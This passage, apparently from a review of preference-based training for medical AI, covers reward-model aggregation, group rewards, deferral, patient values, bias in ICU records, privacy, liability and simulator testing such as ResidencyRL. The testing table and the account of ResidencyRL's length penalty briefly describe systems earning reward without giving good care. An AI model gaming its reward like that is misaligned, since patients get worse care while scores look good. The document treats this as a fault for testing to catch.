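Early intubation beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Waiting beats intubation 40% of the time and the mask 100% of the time, so it scores 0.7. The reward model now ranks waiting above early intubation, although nobody has changed their mind about those two or ranks the mask first. The six could reverse this by claiming to prefer the mask to waiting, which would cut waiting's score to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the system have a reason to misreport their preferences.

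Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In one version the reward model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each option, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ is a warning that something the model can't see, such as the rater's identity, affects how good the option seems.

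The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the reward model was trained without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. The researchers measured the share of the variation in reward that came from the answers themselves and not from hidden context. The method detected the conflict between the criteria, because this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

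They then made the reward more cautious by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its range. They measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one when the prompt was designed to trick the chatbot.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Correctly picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, scored by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
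| Range, scored by its bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since without it the new model did worse than the old one. The raters were not clinicians, and in medicine this kind of caution has a drawback, because it penalises answers that people disagree about. An answer that recommends early intubation could score lower than one that tells the family to talk to the doctor, because no one would object to the second.

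The method doesn't fully solve the original problem either. A 60% preference requires the difference in means to be about a quarter of the combined spread, so a difference of 0.25 with a spread of 1 fits the ten votes as well as a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Distinguishing between these requires comparisons among many options, and even then the method doesn't identify who disagrees with whom.

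### A reward for each group

If developers record which rater made each choice, they can look for groups of raters with similar preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to its assigned raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains the policy in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest reward and improving the policy for that group.

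To show why this might be needed, the researchers trained a single reward model on two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. MaxMin-RLHF sorted the raters into the right groups within four rounds. In one test, its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45% of the time, respectively.

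GPT-4 simulated the raters in these experiments, using written descriptions of what each group preferred. It also judged the results, on only 50 prompts. Real clinicians would probably not divide so neatly into two groups.

Deciding which group is worst off raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose each camp in the intubation case gets a reward of 1 for its preferred plan and 0 for the other. If the policy intubates early with probability p, the expected reward is p for the camp that prefers early intubation and 1 − p for the other. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lower of the two is highest at p = 0.5, so the policy would choose each plan half the time, even if one camp had nine members and the other had one.

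Adding 1 to all of the first camp's rewards doesn't change their predicted choices, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. But the first camp now gets 1 + p, so the second camp is always worse off and the policy always waits. The comparisons cannot determine which version is right. A designer has to fix a common zero point, for instance by measuring how much each camp gains over the starting model, and this choice can decide the treatment.

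Protecting the worst-off group also makes sense only when the groups differ in values. If a small group of clinicians mistakenly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, MaxMin-RLHF will still train the model to satisfy them. The groups consist of raters, so the worst-off group of clinicians may not correspond to any group of patients.

### Asking for a reason

Asking each rater for a little more information could reduce the guesswork. In *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also ask, for each comparison, whether at least one of the actions is dangerous. The answer changes the training label, which is the target probability of choosing the first action.

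| Rater's answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Prefers the first, and the second is dangerous | 1 |
| Prefers the first, no danger | 0.75 |
| No preference | 0.5 |
| Prefers the second, no danger | 0.25 |
| Prefers the second, and the first is dangerous | 0 |

If the six clinicians prefer early intubation but see no danger in waiting, and the four consider early intubation dangerous for this patient, the average label is (6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.45, so the policy would lean slightly towards waiting. A plain vote would have favoured early intubation. Danger warnings capture some of the strength of feeling that ordinary comparisons lose, but they also give extra weight to clinicians who readily call options dangerous.

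After a warning, the system requests feedback on other actions it could have taken in the same situation. A medical version might follow a warning about one dose by requesting feedback on the next lower and higher doses.

The main experiments used a small grid in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. A program that knew the best moves stood in for the human teacher. In the more cautious of two settings, the agent drowned at least once in 6.1% of training runs with plain preferences, 3.4% with warnings and 2% with warnings and follow-up questions. With warnings alone, the agent had to consult its teacher 31 times, up from 26 with plain preferences. Adding follow-up questions brought this back to 26, counting each batch of questions as one consultation. People also used this method to train a small robot in a few minutes.

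None of this involved medicine, and Kazantzidis and colleagues set aside cases where people disagree about the right answer. Everyone can see the water in a grid, but clinicians may disagree about whether early intubation is dangerous at all, and then their warnings conflict just as the preferences did. It might be more useful to ask clinicians why they chose as they did, with options such as "I assumed the patient was tiring" and "I would not accept this risk". Their answers would help to separate missing information from differences in values, if they answered more carefully than they do when asked why they dismissed an alert.

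### Offering more than one treatment

Sometimes a system can offer several treatments instead of choosing one. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, train a system to recommend a set of treatments with nearly the same expected reward, so that a clinician or patient can choose among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects.

Tang and colleagues choose which treatments to include in the set by judging each one on the assumption that every later choice will be the worst in its own set. If the set instead kept every treatment worth at least 95% of the best one, assuming perfect decisions afterwards, the losses could compound. In a sepsis record with 18 four-hour steps, a clinician who picked the worst permitted option every time could end up with as little as 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of the best value.

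They applied this to the records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. Ignoring discounting, a patient with a 95% chance of survival under the best treatment has a value of 90. The 5% margin allows treatments with a value as low as 85.5, which lowers the chance of survival by up to 2.25 percentage points. For a patient with a 60% chance, the margin allows a drop of only half a point. Below 50%, the value is negative and the formula no longer works. The system then recommends only the single best action, so the patients most likely to die get no alternatives, although their families may have the hardest choices to make.

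About half of the patient states had more than one option. Most of these sets of options grouped similar amounts of fluid together and looked reasonable. But in some states the system rated very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors as nearly equal to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that neither option made a difference. Sparse or confounded records could produce the same result, and a clinician shown both options would have no way to tell which explanation was right.

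In off-policy evaluation, offering a choice lowered the estimated value by 3% or 8%, depending on the method. An intensive care doctor who co-authored the paper helped interpret the sets, but the evaluation used past records and did not observe clinicians choosing from the sets. The quality of the sets is also limited by the quality of the reward. Two treatments with equal survival might leave patients with very different lives, so showing both is useful only if the clinician also sees how they differ.

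### Reporting uncertainty and handing the decision back

Another option is to keep the disagreement visible, as Stutz and colleagues did for a system that identifies 419 skin conditions from photographs. About six dermatologists had ranked the possible diagnoses for each case. A simple way to combine rankings gives a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, ½ for each second and ⅓ for each third, then treats the diagnosis with the highest total as correct. The researchers instead generated many plausible combined rankings and measured how often the same diagnosis came first.

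In at least a quarter of cases, the top diagnosis changed between plausible versions of the answer key often enough to leave substantial uncertainty. For one photograph, melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, could swap places in the ranking with a harmless growth of blood vessels. Overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between versions, enough to change which of two similar systems looks better. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk helped, but many cases remained uncertain.

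The result depends on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists, which Stutz and colleagues varied because they had no good way to estimate it. More raters can reduce uncertainty about what the majority prefers, but they don't remove disagreement among clinicians. Starting from no prior opinion, 6 votes out of 10 for early intubation give a 73% probability that most clinicians prefer it. With 60 votes out of 100, the probability rises to 98%, but two in five clinicians still prefer something else. The system should report both the probability that most clinicians prefer early intubation and the share who do.

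A system can also defer, making no recommendation and leaving the decision to a clinician. For a factual question, a designer might give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for deferring and −c for a mistake. At 60% confidence, an answer earns 0.6 − 0.4c points on average, so the system should defer if c is greater than 1.5. A question of values has no mistakes to count, so the designer has to decide directly how large a dissenting minority should trigger a deferral.

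Systems often decide when to defer to a person by how unfamiliar a situation is, rather than by how much clinicians disagree about it. In the method that Kazantzidis and colleagues tested, the probability of asking a person first is 0.95 raised to the number of questions already asked in that situation, so it falls below half after 14 questions. A hospital sees the intubation dilemma every week, so such a system would soon stop asking about it, even if its clinicians remained evenly divided.

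Deferring to the clinician on duty also means that treatment again depends on who that is, since six clinicians in ten would still intubate early. But a clinician at the bedside can find out what the patient wants.

### Several views in one answer

Language models can describe a disagreement as well as settle it. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, built a test of how well they do this on health questions, with 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. It covers three ways for a model to reflect different values, which in the intubation case would look like this:

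- **Overton:** the answer sets out the case for both plans.
- **Steerable:** the answer follows a stated priority, such as avoiding a ventilator if at all possible.
- **Distributional:** the model recommends early intubation in about 60% of its answers, like the clinicians.

The distributional approach suits a model that predicts survey results. As treatment advice, it would give identical patients different recommendations by chance.

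Shetty and colleagues tested eight models, all now old. ChatGPT's answers about situations such as refusing vaccination covered 27% of the relevant values. Telling it to consider different perspectives raised this to 32%, while an elaborate method that combined several models with different outlooks lowered it to 18%.

More recent models may do better. In the 2026 study by Chandak and colleagues, the models' explanations mentioned 86% of the values at stake, although the test covered only four broad principles: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. The models nearly always recommended a single option, even when the researchers removed the instruction to choose, so a reader who skips to the recommendation misses the balance in the explanation.

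The same researchers used a formula like Bradley–Terry, with the reward as a weighted sum, to estimate how much weight each model's choices gave to the four principles. Four of the 12 models gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact figures depend heavily on how the options are labelled. When other physicians re-labelled which principles each option served, the top-ranked principle changed for half of the models, but the models that differed most from the physicians were largely the same. A hospital that adopts one of those models would give every patient advice that leans the same way.

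The study measured these priorities but did not try to change them. VITAL's questions come from opinion surveys and collections of moral dilemmas, so they don't show what clinicians would want a model to say. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) and *VISPA* (2026) present later methods that aim to improve on the results in VITAL, and both use the same questions. For *VISPA*, two outside annotators and GPT-4 judged which answers reflected more points of view. That is a reasonable test of breadth, but an answer can mention every point of view and still misstate the medical risks of each option.

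## Ethical questions: values, consent and responsibility

In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) use the case of a 14-year-old boy to ask whose values a medical AI system reflects. He has long been shorter than about nine in ten boys his age, and his family asks about growth hormone. In a test that stimulates the hormone, his level peaks at 8. Doctors in the US call anything above 10 normal, while many other countries use 7, so the diagnosis depends partly on where he lives. Treatment would involve about two years of daily injections, with rare side effects and perhaps no gain in adult height. The boy may think a possible gain of 2 cm is worth it when his specialist does not. His parents, the insurer and the drug's manufacturer may each have another view.

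Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider this case from the viewpoints of the specialist, the insurer and the parents, with the same medical facts each time. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), the model recommended treatment from the specialist's viewpoint and gave a scientific argument for refusing it from the insurer's.

### What a clinician's preference can settle

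The specialist is best placed to interpret the hormone test and estimate how many centimetres the injections might add, but the boy knows more about how much he minds being short and how much he would mind the injections. Neither of them should decide alone whether other people's premiums should pay for the treatment.

When a clinician compares two written answers about this boy, their single choice covers all of these matters. The reward model therefore cannot separate the clinician's knowledge of hormones from their opinion about whether short boys should want to be taller.

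Decision analysis, which doctors have used since the 1950s, estimates the probability of each outcome separately from its value to the patient. In the earlier reward for organ support, 100 × probability of survival − w × days of support, the patient's values could set w. A clinician could ask how many percentage points of survival the patient would give up to avoid ten days on machines. If the patient says 2, w is 0.2 and the system recommends treatment A, which saves more lives. If the patient says 5, w is 0.5 and the system recommends treatment B, which needs less support.

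This resembles the standard gamble, in which an interviewer varies the risk of death until the person has no preference between taking the risk and living in poorer health. Yu and colleagues caution that the answers depend on how the interviewer frames the question, and that interviews take time. Researchers therefore often survey the general public and apply the average to everyone, though it may suit few individuals. A patient in septic shock usually can't answer the question.

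### Should the system adopt the patient's values?

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues for "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's own goals determine how treatments are ranked. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended, and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. A patient who would prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects received a list based on someone else's priority, and neither the patient nor the doctor was told that the ranking contained a value judgement. McDougall doesn't think discussing the list afterwards is enough, because the patient is then reacting to an order that is already fixed.

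In an exchange with McDougall, Ezio Di Nucci objected that a ranking is only advice, and the doctor and patient still decide. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits that exchange. The objection has some force for experienced doctors, who in the sepsis studies rarely adopted advice that contradicted their first assessment. It is much weaker for a patient using a chatbot alone, who may have no assessment of their own to compare with the ranking.

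A more serious objection is that patients sometimes need protection from their own requests. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes soft paternalism, which overrides people whose capacity or information is reduced, from hard paternalism, which overrides competent and informed people. It can be difficult to know which one applies. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of a 2026 article by Goldberg and colleagues, describes a young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia who refuses food supplements. Among clinicians asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models also split. A system that adopted her stated wishes would support the refusal, although her illness may be causing it.

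A designer could combine the two positions by setting professional limits first, then using the patient's values to choose among the remaining treatments. The boy's family could then decide whether a small gain justifies the injections but could not obtain a dangerous dose. For this to work, the limits must exclude few treatments. If clinicians exclude every option that shortens life, a dying patient who cares most about comfort cannot choose it over a longer life.

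Fixed weights also miss how a patient's values may change during a good consultation. In the deliberative model of the doctor-patient relationship, the doctor discusses the patient's values as well as asking about them. The boy might feel differently about 2 cm after talking about why he wants it, but a questionnaire at the start would have recorded only his first answer.

### PiPrO: giving patients a share of the reward

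A model trained only on clinicians' feedback can misjudge what matters to patients, even for ordinary prescriptions. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* cites a survey experiment that compared six features of cholesterol drugs. Patients ranked the risk of liver damage first, the way the drug is taken second and how often it is taken third. Clinicians ranked the way the drug is taken and how often it is taken last.

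Several methods try to include both sides. Some adjust the balance between survival and quality of life to each patient's stated preferences. Others have a simulated doctor and a simulated patient negotiate a treatment. PiPrO, published in March 2026, instead learns how much weight to give community members and physicians as two groups. Its designers tested it on 10,000 invented cases, in which the system had to predict an outcome such as whether a patient would take their medicine as prescribed:

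1. A language model, Llama 3.1, converts two descriptions of each case into lists of numbers. One reflects a community view and the other a physician's view.
2. A small neural network scores each description, and the system blends the scores: α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score. The blend becomes a yes-or-no prediction.
3. The system compares its prediction with simulated feedback from each group. The reward is its agreement with both, again weighted by α.
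4. After 100 rounds with α held fixed, training begins to move α towards values that earn more reward.

The simulated community commented on every case but sometimes gave a wrong answer at random. The simulated physicians commented on only a sample of cases and tended to say that the patient would take the medicine. α moved towards the physicians as the community's answers became noisier, and towards the community as the physicians became more biased. When both were unreliable, it stayed near 0.5. The average prediction error fell from about 0.37 to between 0.09 and 0.10.

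Training often failed to find the most accurate value of α, the weight given to the community. When the researchers fixed α by hand, predictions were best between about 0.4 and 0.6, yet training pushed α towards 0 or 1 whenever only one group was unreliable. The reward probably explains this. If predictions match the community 90% of the time and physicians 80%, the reward is 0.9α + 0.8(1 − α), which is highest when the community has all the weight. Apart from a mild penalty for extreme values, the reward therefore favours giving more weight to whichever group the predictions already match better. In one setting where neither group made errors, α still rose to nearly 1, perhaps because physicians gave less feedback.

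A larger problem is that both simulated groups were reporting the same fact, with different kinds of error, rather than expressing different preferences. α therefore measured their reliability, which can't settle how much a patient's dislike of daily injections should count. PiPrO also uses one α for every case, so it cannot rely on physicians for the hormone test and on the boy for the value of 2 cm.

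No patients or clinicians took part in the simulation, so it can't show whether real groups would give usable feedback or whether patients would benefit. Its designers propose recording the preferences and reasons of real patients and clinicians when they disagree, then randomising who receives PiPrO's recommendations.

### The Human Values Project

Researchers need a way to measure a model's values before changing them. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to record how people make medical decisions in many settings and how they think those decisions should be made. According to Mount Sinai's *A Thoughtful Way to Adopt AI in Health Care*, the project also aims to measure models' default behaviour and how far developers can change it.

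An early experiment used triage, the decision about which patient to see first. Kohane, a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics, judged 200 pairs of simulated patients and gave the same pairs to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Harvard Magazine reports that all three did well on easy pairs but agreed with him much less when both patients urgently needed care. Gemini came closest to his choices. When he supplied examples of his decisions, GPT-4 became more consistent and moved closer to him, while Claude became less consistent and moved further away. Giving a model examples was therefore not a dependable way to pass on a clinician's priorities, at least with those models, which are now old.

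*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a measure for experiments of this kind, argues that triage has no single gold standard. Agreement with Kohane shows only that a model resembles one doctor. A larger panel helps. Chandak and colleagues, including Kohane, compared 12 models with 25 physicians and found that most of the models had priorities within the physicians' range. But the panel included no patients, so a model could fall within that range and still differ from what most patients want.

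Goldberg and colleagues propose a label for each system, called Values In the Model, that would report how it resolves a library of clinical dilemmas. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains that the label could compare a system's choices separately with those of patients, clinicians and insurers. For a man with back pain, it might show that one system tends to order scans and another tends to wait, perhaps because of who pays. The library would need to be replaced regularly because it would probably end up in developers' training data.

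### Unequal care in the records

Clinicians' decisions can also reflect values that nobody would defend. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* looked for signs of this in the Boston intensive care records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. As described earlier, the method infers a reward, discards unusual records (here half of them) and infers the reward again. The researchers then measured how far the expected reward of each patient's treatment fell below that of the best available action, and compared this shortfall across demographic groups.

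In the low blood pressure data, the average shortfall was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.026), on a reward scale from −1 to 1. It was also larger for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, than for those on Medicare (by 0.0111, p = 0.0098), and larger for single patients than for married ones (by 0.0138, p < 0.001). The researchers found no significant differences between groups in sepsis, and suggest that clearer guidelines for sepsis leave less room for bias.

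These results justify investigation but are weak evidence of worse care. The racial difference is about half of 1% of the reward scale. The paper reports 16 demographic comparisons, and after a standard correction for that many, only the marital status result would remain significant. The paper is also inconsistent. Its introduction places the racial difference in sepsis, and its table and text don't match on insurance and language. Most importantly, the shortfall measures how far treatment differed from what other doctors usually did. Patients whose records the method removed were no more likely to have died in hospital. White patients made up 86% of the low blood pressure group, so the consensus mostly describes how doctors treated White patients.

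A system can preserve unequal care even if it is trained without error. Suppose doctors give a drug to 80% of White patients and 60% of Black patients who need it equally. Under the exponential model of inverse reinforcement learning, the drug's inferred advantage over waiting is ln 4, or 1.39, for White patients and ln 1.5, or 0.41, for Black patients. The algorithm rates the drug as less valuable for Black patients because doctors gave it to them less often.

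Testing the system against doctors' decisions would make copying their unequal treatment rates look like a success. If the two groups are the same size, a policy that copies those rates matches 60% of decisions on average, while one that treats 70% of each group matches 58%.

Leaving race out of the data is only a partial remedy, since insurance or language can stand in for it, and the omission has consequences of its own. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting a standard estimate of kidney function if the patient was Black. Yu and colleagues recount that the adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, but hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force then recommended a formula without race that tried to balance accuracy and fairness.

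Sometimes it is better not to treat the expert's judgement as the target. Yu and colleagues cite a system that found features in knee X-rays that radiologists' standard severity grades did not capture, and that explained part of the gap in pain between Black and White patients. A system trained only to reproduce the grades would not have been trained to find those features.

### Consent and privacy

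A patient who agrees to treatment has not obviously agreed to let a company train a model on the doctor's notes. Hospitals often remove names before sharing records, but a rare combination of symptoms can still identify someone, and a language model may memorise it. Clinicians have an interest too, because a doctor who clicks "reject" to continue working may not know that the click will train a product or help estimate the doctor's ability.

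*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) addresses the risk of exposure by training a medical chatbot with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Adding or removing an example can change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. To enforce the limit, the algorithm caps each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise. PrivMedChat does this in all three stages of RLHF, and the ε values of the stages add up.

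The system learns from conversations between doctors and patients. It treats each doctor's real reply as the better answer and pairs it with a reply from a language model told to respond as a non-expert. This saves the cost of hiring clinicians to compare answers, but the doctors supplied these preferences without being asked to.

The table shows results on 500 questions from PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research. The last column gives the best result from six methods of guessing whether a conversation was in the training data, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

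| Model | ε | All questions correct | Correct when the answer is "no" | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | None | 55.4% | 0.6% | 0.518 |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | None | 64.2% | 52.6% | 0.548 |
| RLHF without privacy | None | 63.6% | 52.0% | 0.547 |
| PrivMedChat | 7 | 54.6% | 4.6% | 0.545 |
| PrivMedChat | 1 | 55.2% | 4.6% | 0.555 |

Adding privacy protection lowered the chatbot's accuracy by nine percentage points, leaving it no better on this test than the model it started from. It answered "yes" to almost everything, which is alarming in a system that people might ask whether a treatment works. Bhujel describes the loss in performance as modest, and it was modest on measures of similarity to doctors' replies. Three language models acting as judges preferred PrivMedChat to the version fine-tuned without privacy, but they did not compare it with RLHF without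 privacy.

The attacks barely worked on any of the models, including one that Bhujel deliberately overtrained, so the experiment can't show how much protection the noise added in practice. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but its strength depends heavily on ε. At ε = 1, an attacker's odds that a conversation was in the data could grow by a factor of 2.7. At ε = 7 the factor is about 1,100, which would be enough to go from even odds to near certainty. The guarantee also covers only single training examples, so a patient who contributed several has weaker protection.

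Privacy protection does not replace consent, because a patient may object to helping an insurer build a tool for refusing claims even if no one could trace the record to them. Asking patients separately about use in care, research and commercial training would respect such objections better than one general form. Withdrawal of consent is harder to honour, because deleting a record does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

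### Who the raters are

Often only a few people give the feedback. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors, whom it had screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, point out that researchers at the AI company Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant in an influential study. They also cite experiments in which raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

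Medical projects recruit more qualified people, but qualifications don't remove conflicts of interest. In several of the studies described earlier, the clinicians who checked the results were also co-authors, including the three who scored discharge summaries and the two who judged the infertility models. They had a stake in the outcome, though they may have been scrupulous. A specialist who takes fees from a growth hormone manufacturer has a different stake in the boy's case. Paying raters per answer could also encourage them to hurry. Developers could publish raters' specialties, countries, rates of pay and industry ties with the data, so that others could check whether preferences vary with these factors.

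### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a system learns from clinicians' comparisons, recommends the wrong treatment and harms a patient. The raters controlled their own judgements but not what the developer did with them. The developer chose the raters and decided how to combine their votes. The hospital chose where to use the system and how much time to give staff for checking it. The treating clinician could reject the recommendation but probably could not see the weights or votes behind it.

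It would be fair for developers, hospitals and clinicians each to answer for the part they controlled. In practice, much of the blame may fall on the clinician, who acted last. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in the November Axios newsletter *Docs' AI risk*, quote Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that responsibility shifts unduly to the human operator because people assume the operator is in control. That month, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. Unless such laws also make developers or hospitals liable, they could leave an injured patient with nobody to claim against.

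The newsletter's figures come from an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI, then asked whether the radiologist was liable. The table shows the results for the brain bleed case.

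| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the chest case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. Bettelheim and Owens report that information about the AI's error rates made participants more lenient in this case too. Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and then deliberate together, so the percentages may not carry over to court. But fear of losing a lawsuit can influence radiologists even if they never lose one.

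Legal pressure does not always favour the usual treatment. An earlier experiment, covered in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, asked 2,000 US adults about doctors who accepted or rejected AI advice on treatment. It suggested that following the AI is legally safer than many doctors think, even when the advice departs from standard care.

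This matters for training because the log records an acceptance made out of fear the same way as a sincere one. Suppose radiologists disagree with 40 of every 100 warnings of an abnormality. Their honest responses would give a reward gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41, in favour of the warnings. If fear of a lawsuit turns half of those rejections into acceptances, the gap becomes ln(80/20), or 1.39. The next version of the system then learns to give such warnings more confidently, which gives radiologists who disagree more reason to fear a lawsuit.

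The distortion probably runs mostly toward accepting the AI's alarms. Participants judged radiologists most harshly for dismissing an alarm the AI had raised, so the safest course for a radiologist is to accept alarms and order another test. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which adds cost and anxiety. A system trained on the resulting feedback would learn that its false alarms were correct.

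A second experiment by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, suggests a way to reduce the problem. In every version, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the flag. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again with the AI's result.

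Reading twice uses up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. But the first reading is also better feedback than any override, because the radiologist makes it before seeing the AI's answer, when there is no advice they could be blamed for rejecting. A developer could avoid much of the effect of legal fear on the reward by training on first readings and keeping the final decisions for studying how people respond to advice.

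## Testing in controlled environments before patients are affected

Training a reward on a radiologist's first reading avoids one distortion in the feedback, but the reward can still be wrong in other ways. Developers can look for faults in a controlled environment, where a bad recommendation does not reach a patient. The term "controlled environment" covers four quite different things.

| Environment | How it works | What it can reveal about a faulty reward | What it can't reveal |
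|---|---|---|---|
| Patient simulator | A program plays the patient and responds to the system's actions | Ways of earning reward without giving good care, even in rare emergencies | Effects that the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Replay of past records | The system makes recommendations for past patients | Strange recommendations, and how they change with the reward's weights | What would have happened under different treatment |
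| Silent trial | The system runs on live patient data, but those giving care don't see its output | Strange recommendations for today's patients, with today's delays and gaps in the data | Whether the advice would help, or how clinicians would respond to it |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator supervises development or testing for a limited time under an agreed plan | Whatever the tests in the plan reveal, and choices that the developer can't justify to an outsider | Anything the plan leaves out |

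### The order of the tests

Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment policy as a ladder with six rungs:

1. Formulation: do the states, actions and reward make clinical sense?
2. Identification: can the records support a fair comparison between treatments?
3. Estimation: does off-policy evaluation suggest better outcomes?
4. Stress testing: does the result survive changes to the reward, the patients or the hospital?
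5. Prospective evaluation: does the system help in real clinical work?
6. Lifecycle: does it still help after launch?

Zhao's sequence of tests starts with replay and simulation, followed by tests on data from elsewhere, a silent trial, limited use with clinicians, and then a controlled study. A sandbox is not a separate step because it is a legal arrangement under which any of these tests could take place.

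Zhao also argues that researchers should report sensitivity to the reward as a main result, not a minor check. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the study has found a problem with the reward rather than the best policy. In the organ-support example, a researcher who tried weights of 0.3 and 0.4 would report that the choice of treatment depends on an unsettled value judgement.

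This test should come early because trying six sets of weights in a simulator requires only computing time, whereas a trial would require six groups of patients.

### ResidencyRL

Some patient simulators consist of equations. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulator for type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted and that models how the body absorbs meals and insulin. There are no such equations for conversations, so developers use language models to simulate the patients.

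*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated cases. Each encounter could run to 60 turns of conversation, plus eight actions such as submitting a diagnosis or a treatment plan. In one case, a woman has swollen lips and says she takes "a blood pressure pill". She names the drug, lisinopril, only if the agent asks directly. She started it two weeks ago, and it is causing the swelling.

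A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades each encounter against the written case. The reward is

3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 each for history-taking, communication, documentation and style) − penalties

with each part scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows what this means for the total.

| Event | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Management plan improves from worst to best | +1.00 |
| Diagnosis improves from worst to best | +0.67 |
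| Any one of the other four parts improves from worst to best | +0.33 |
| Agent recommends a contraindicated treatment | −3 |
| Agent misses a warning sign in an adversarial case | −3 |
| Agent invents information about the patient | −2 |
| Conversation reaches 40 turns | −1 |

The length penalty starts at 30 turns with a value of 0.1. Liévin and colleagues added it because the agent otherwise worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms. But ten more turns reduce the reward by 0.9, so an agent that needs them to turn the worst diagnosis into the best one loses reward overall unless the rest of its work improves too. The penalties are also capped at a total of 3, so after one contraindicated treatment, a second dangerous mistake doesn't reduce the reward any further. The paper gives results for only one set of weights, so it doesn't show how much these choices matter.

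The researchers tested the agent on 200 new adversarial cases, in which patients play down symptoms, hide facts or resist advice.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis scored at least 4 out of 5 | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended a contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Rated the case as less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

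The first row is the paper's measure of diagnostic accuracy. The confidence intervals for 81.0% and 88.0% overlap slightly, and in routine cases accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%. The same grading system produced these scores and supplied the reward, and Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores mainly show the agent learned what it was trained on. On two sets of cases from an outside benchmark, accuracy rose by 4.2 and 6.5 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

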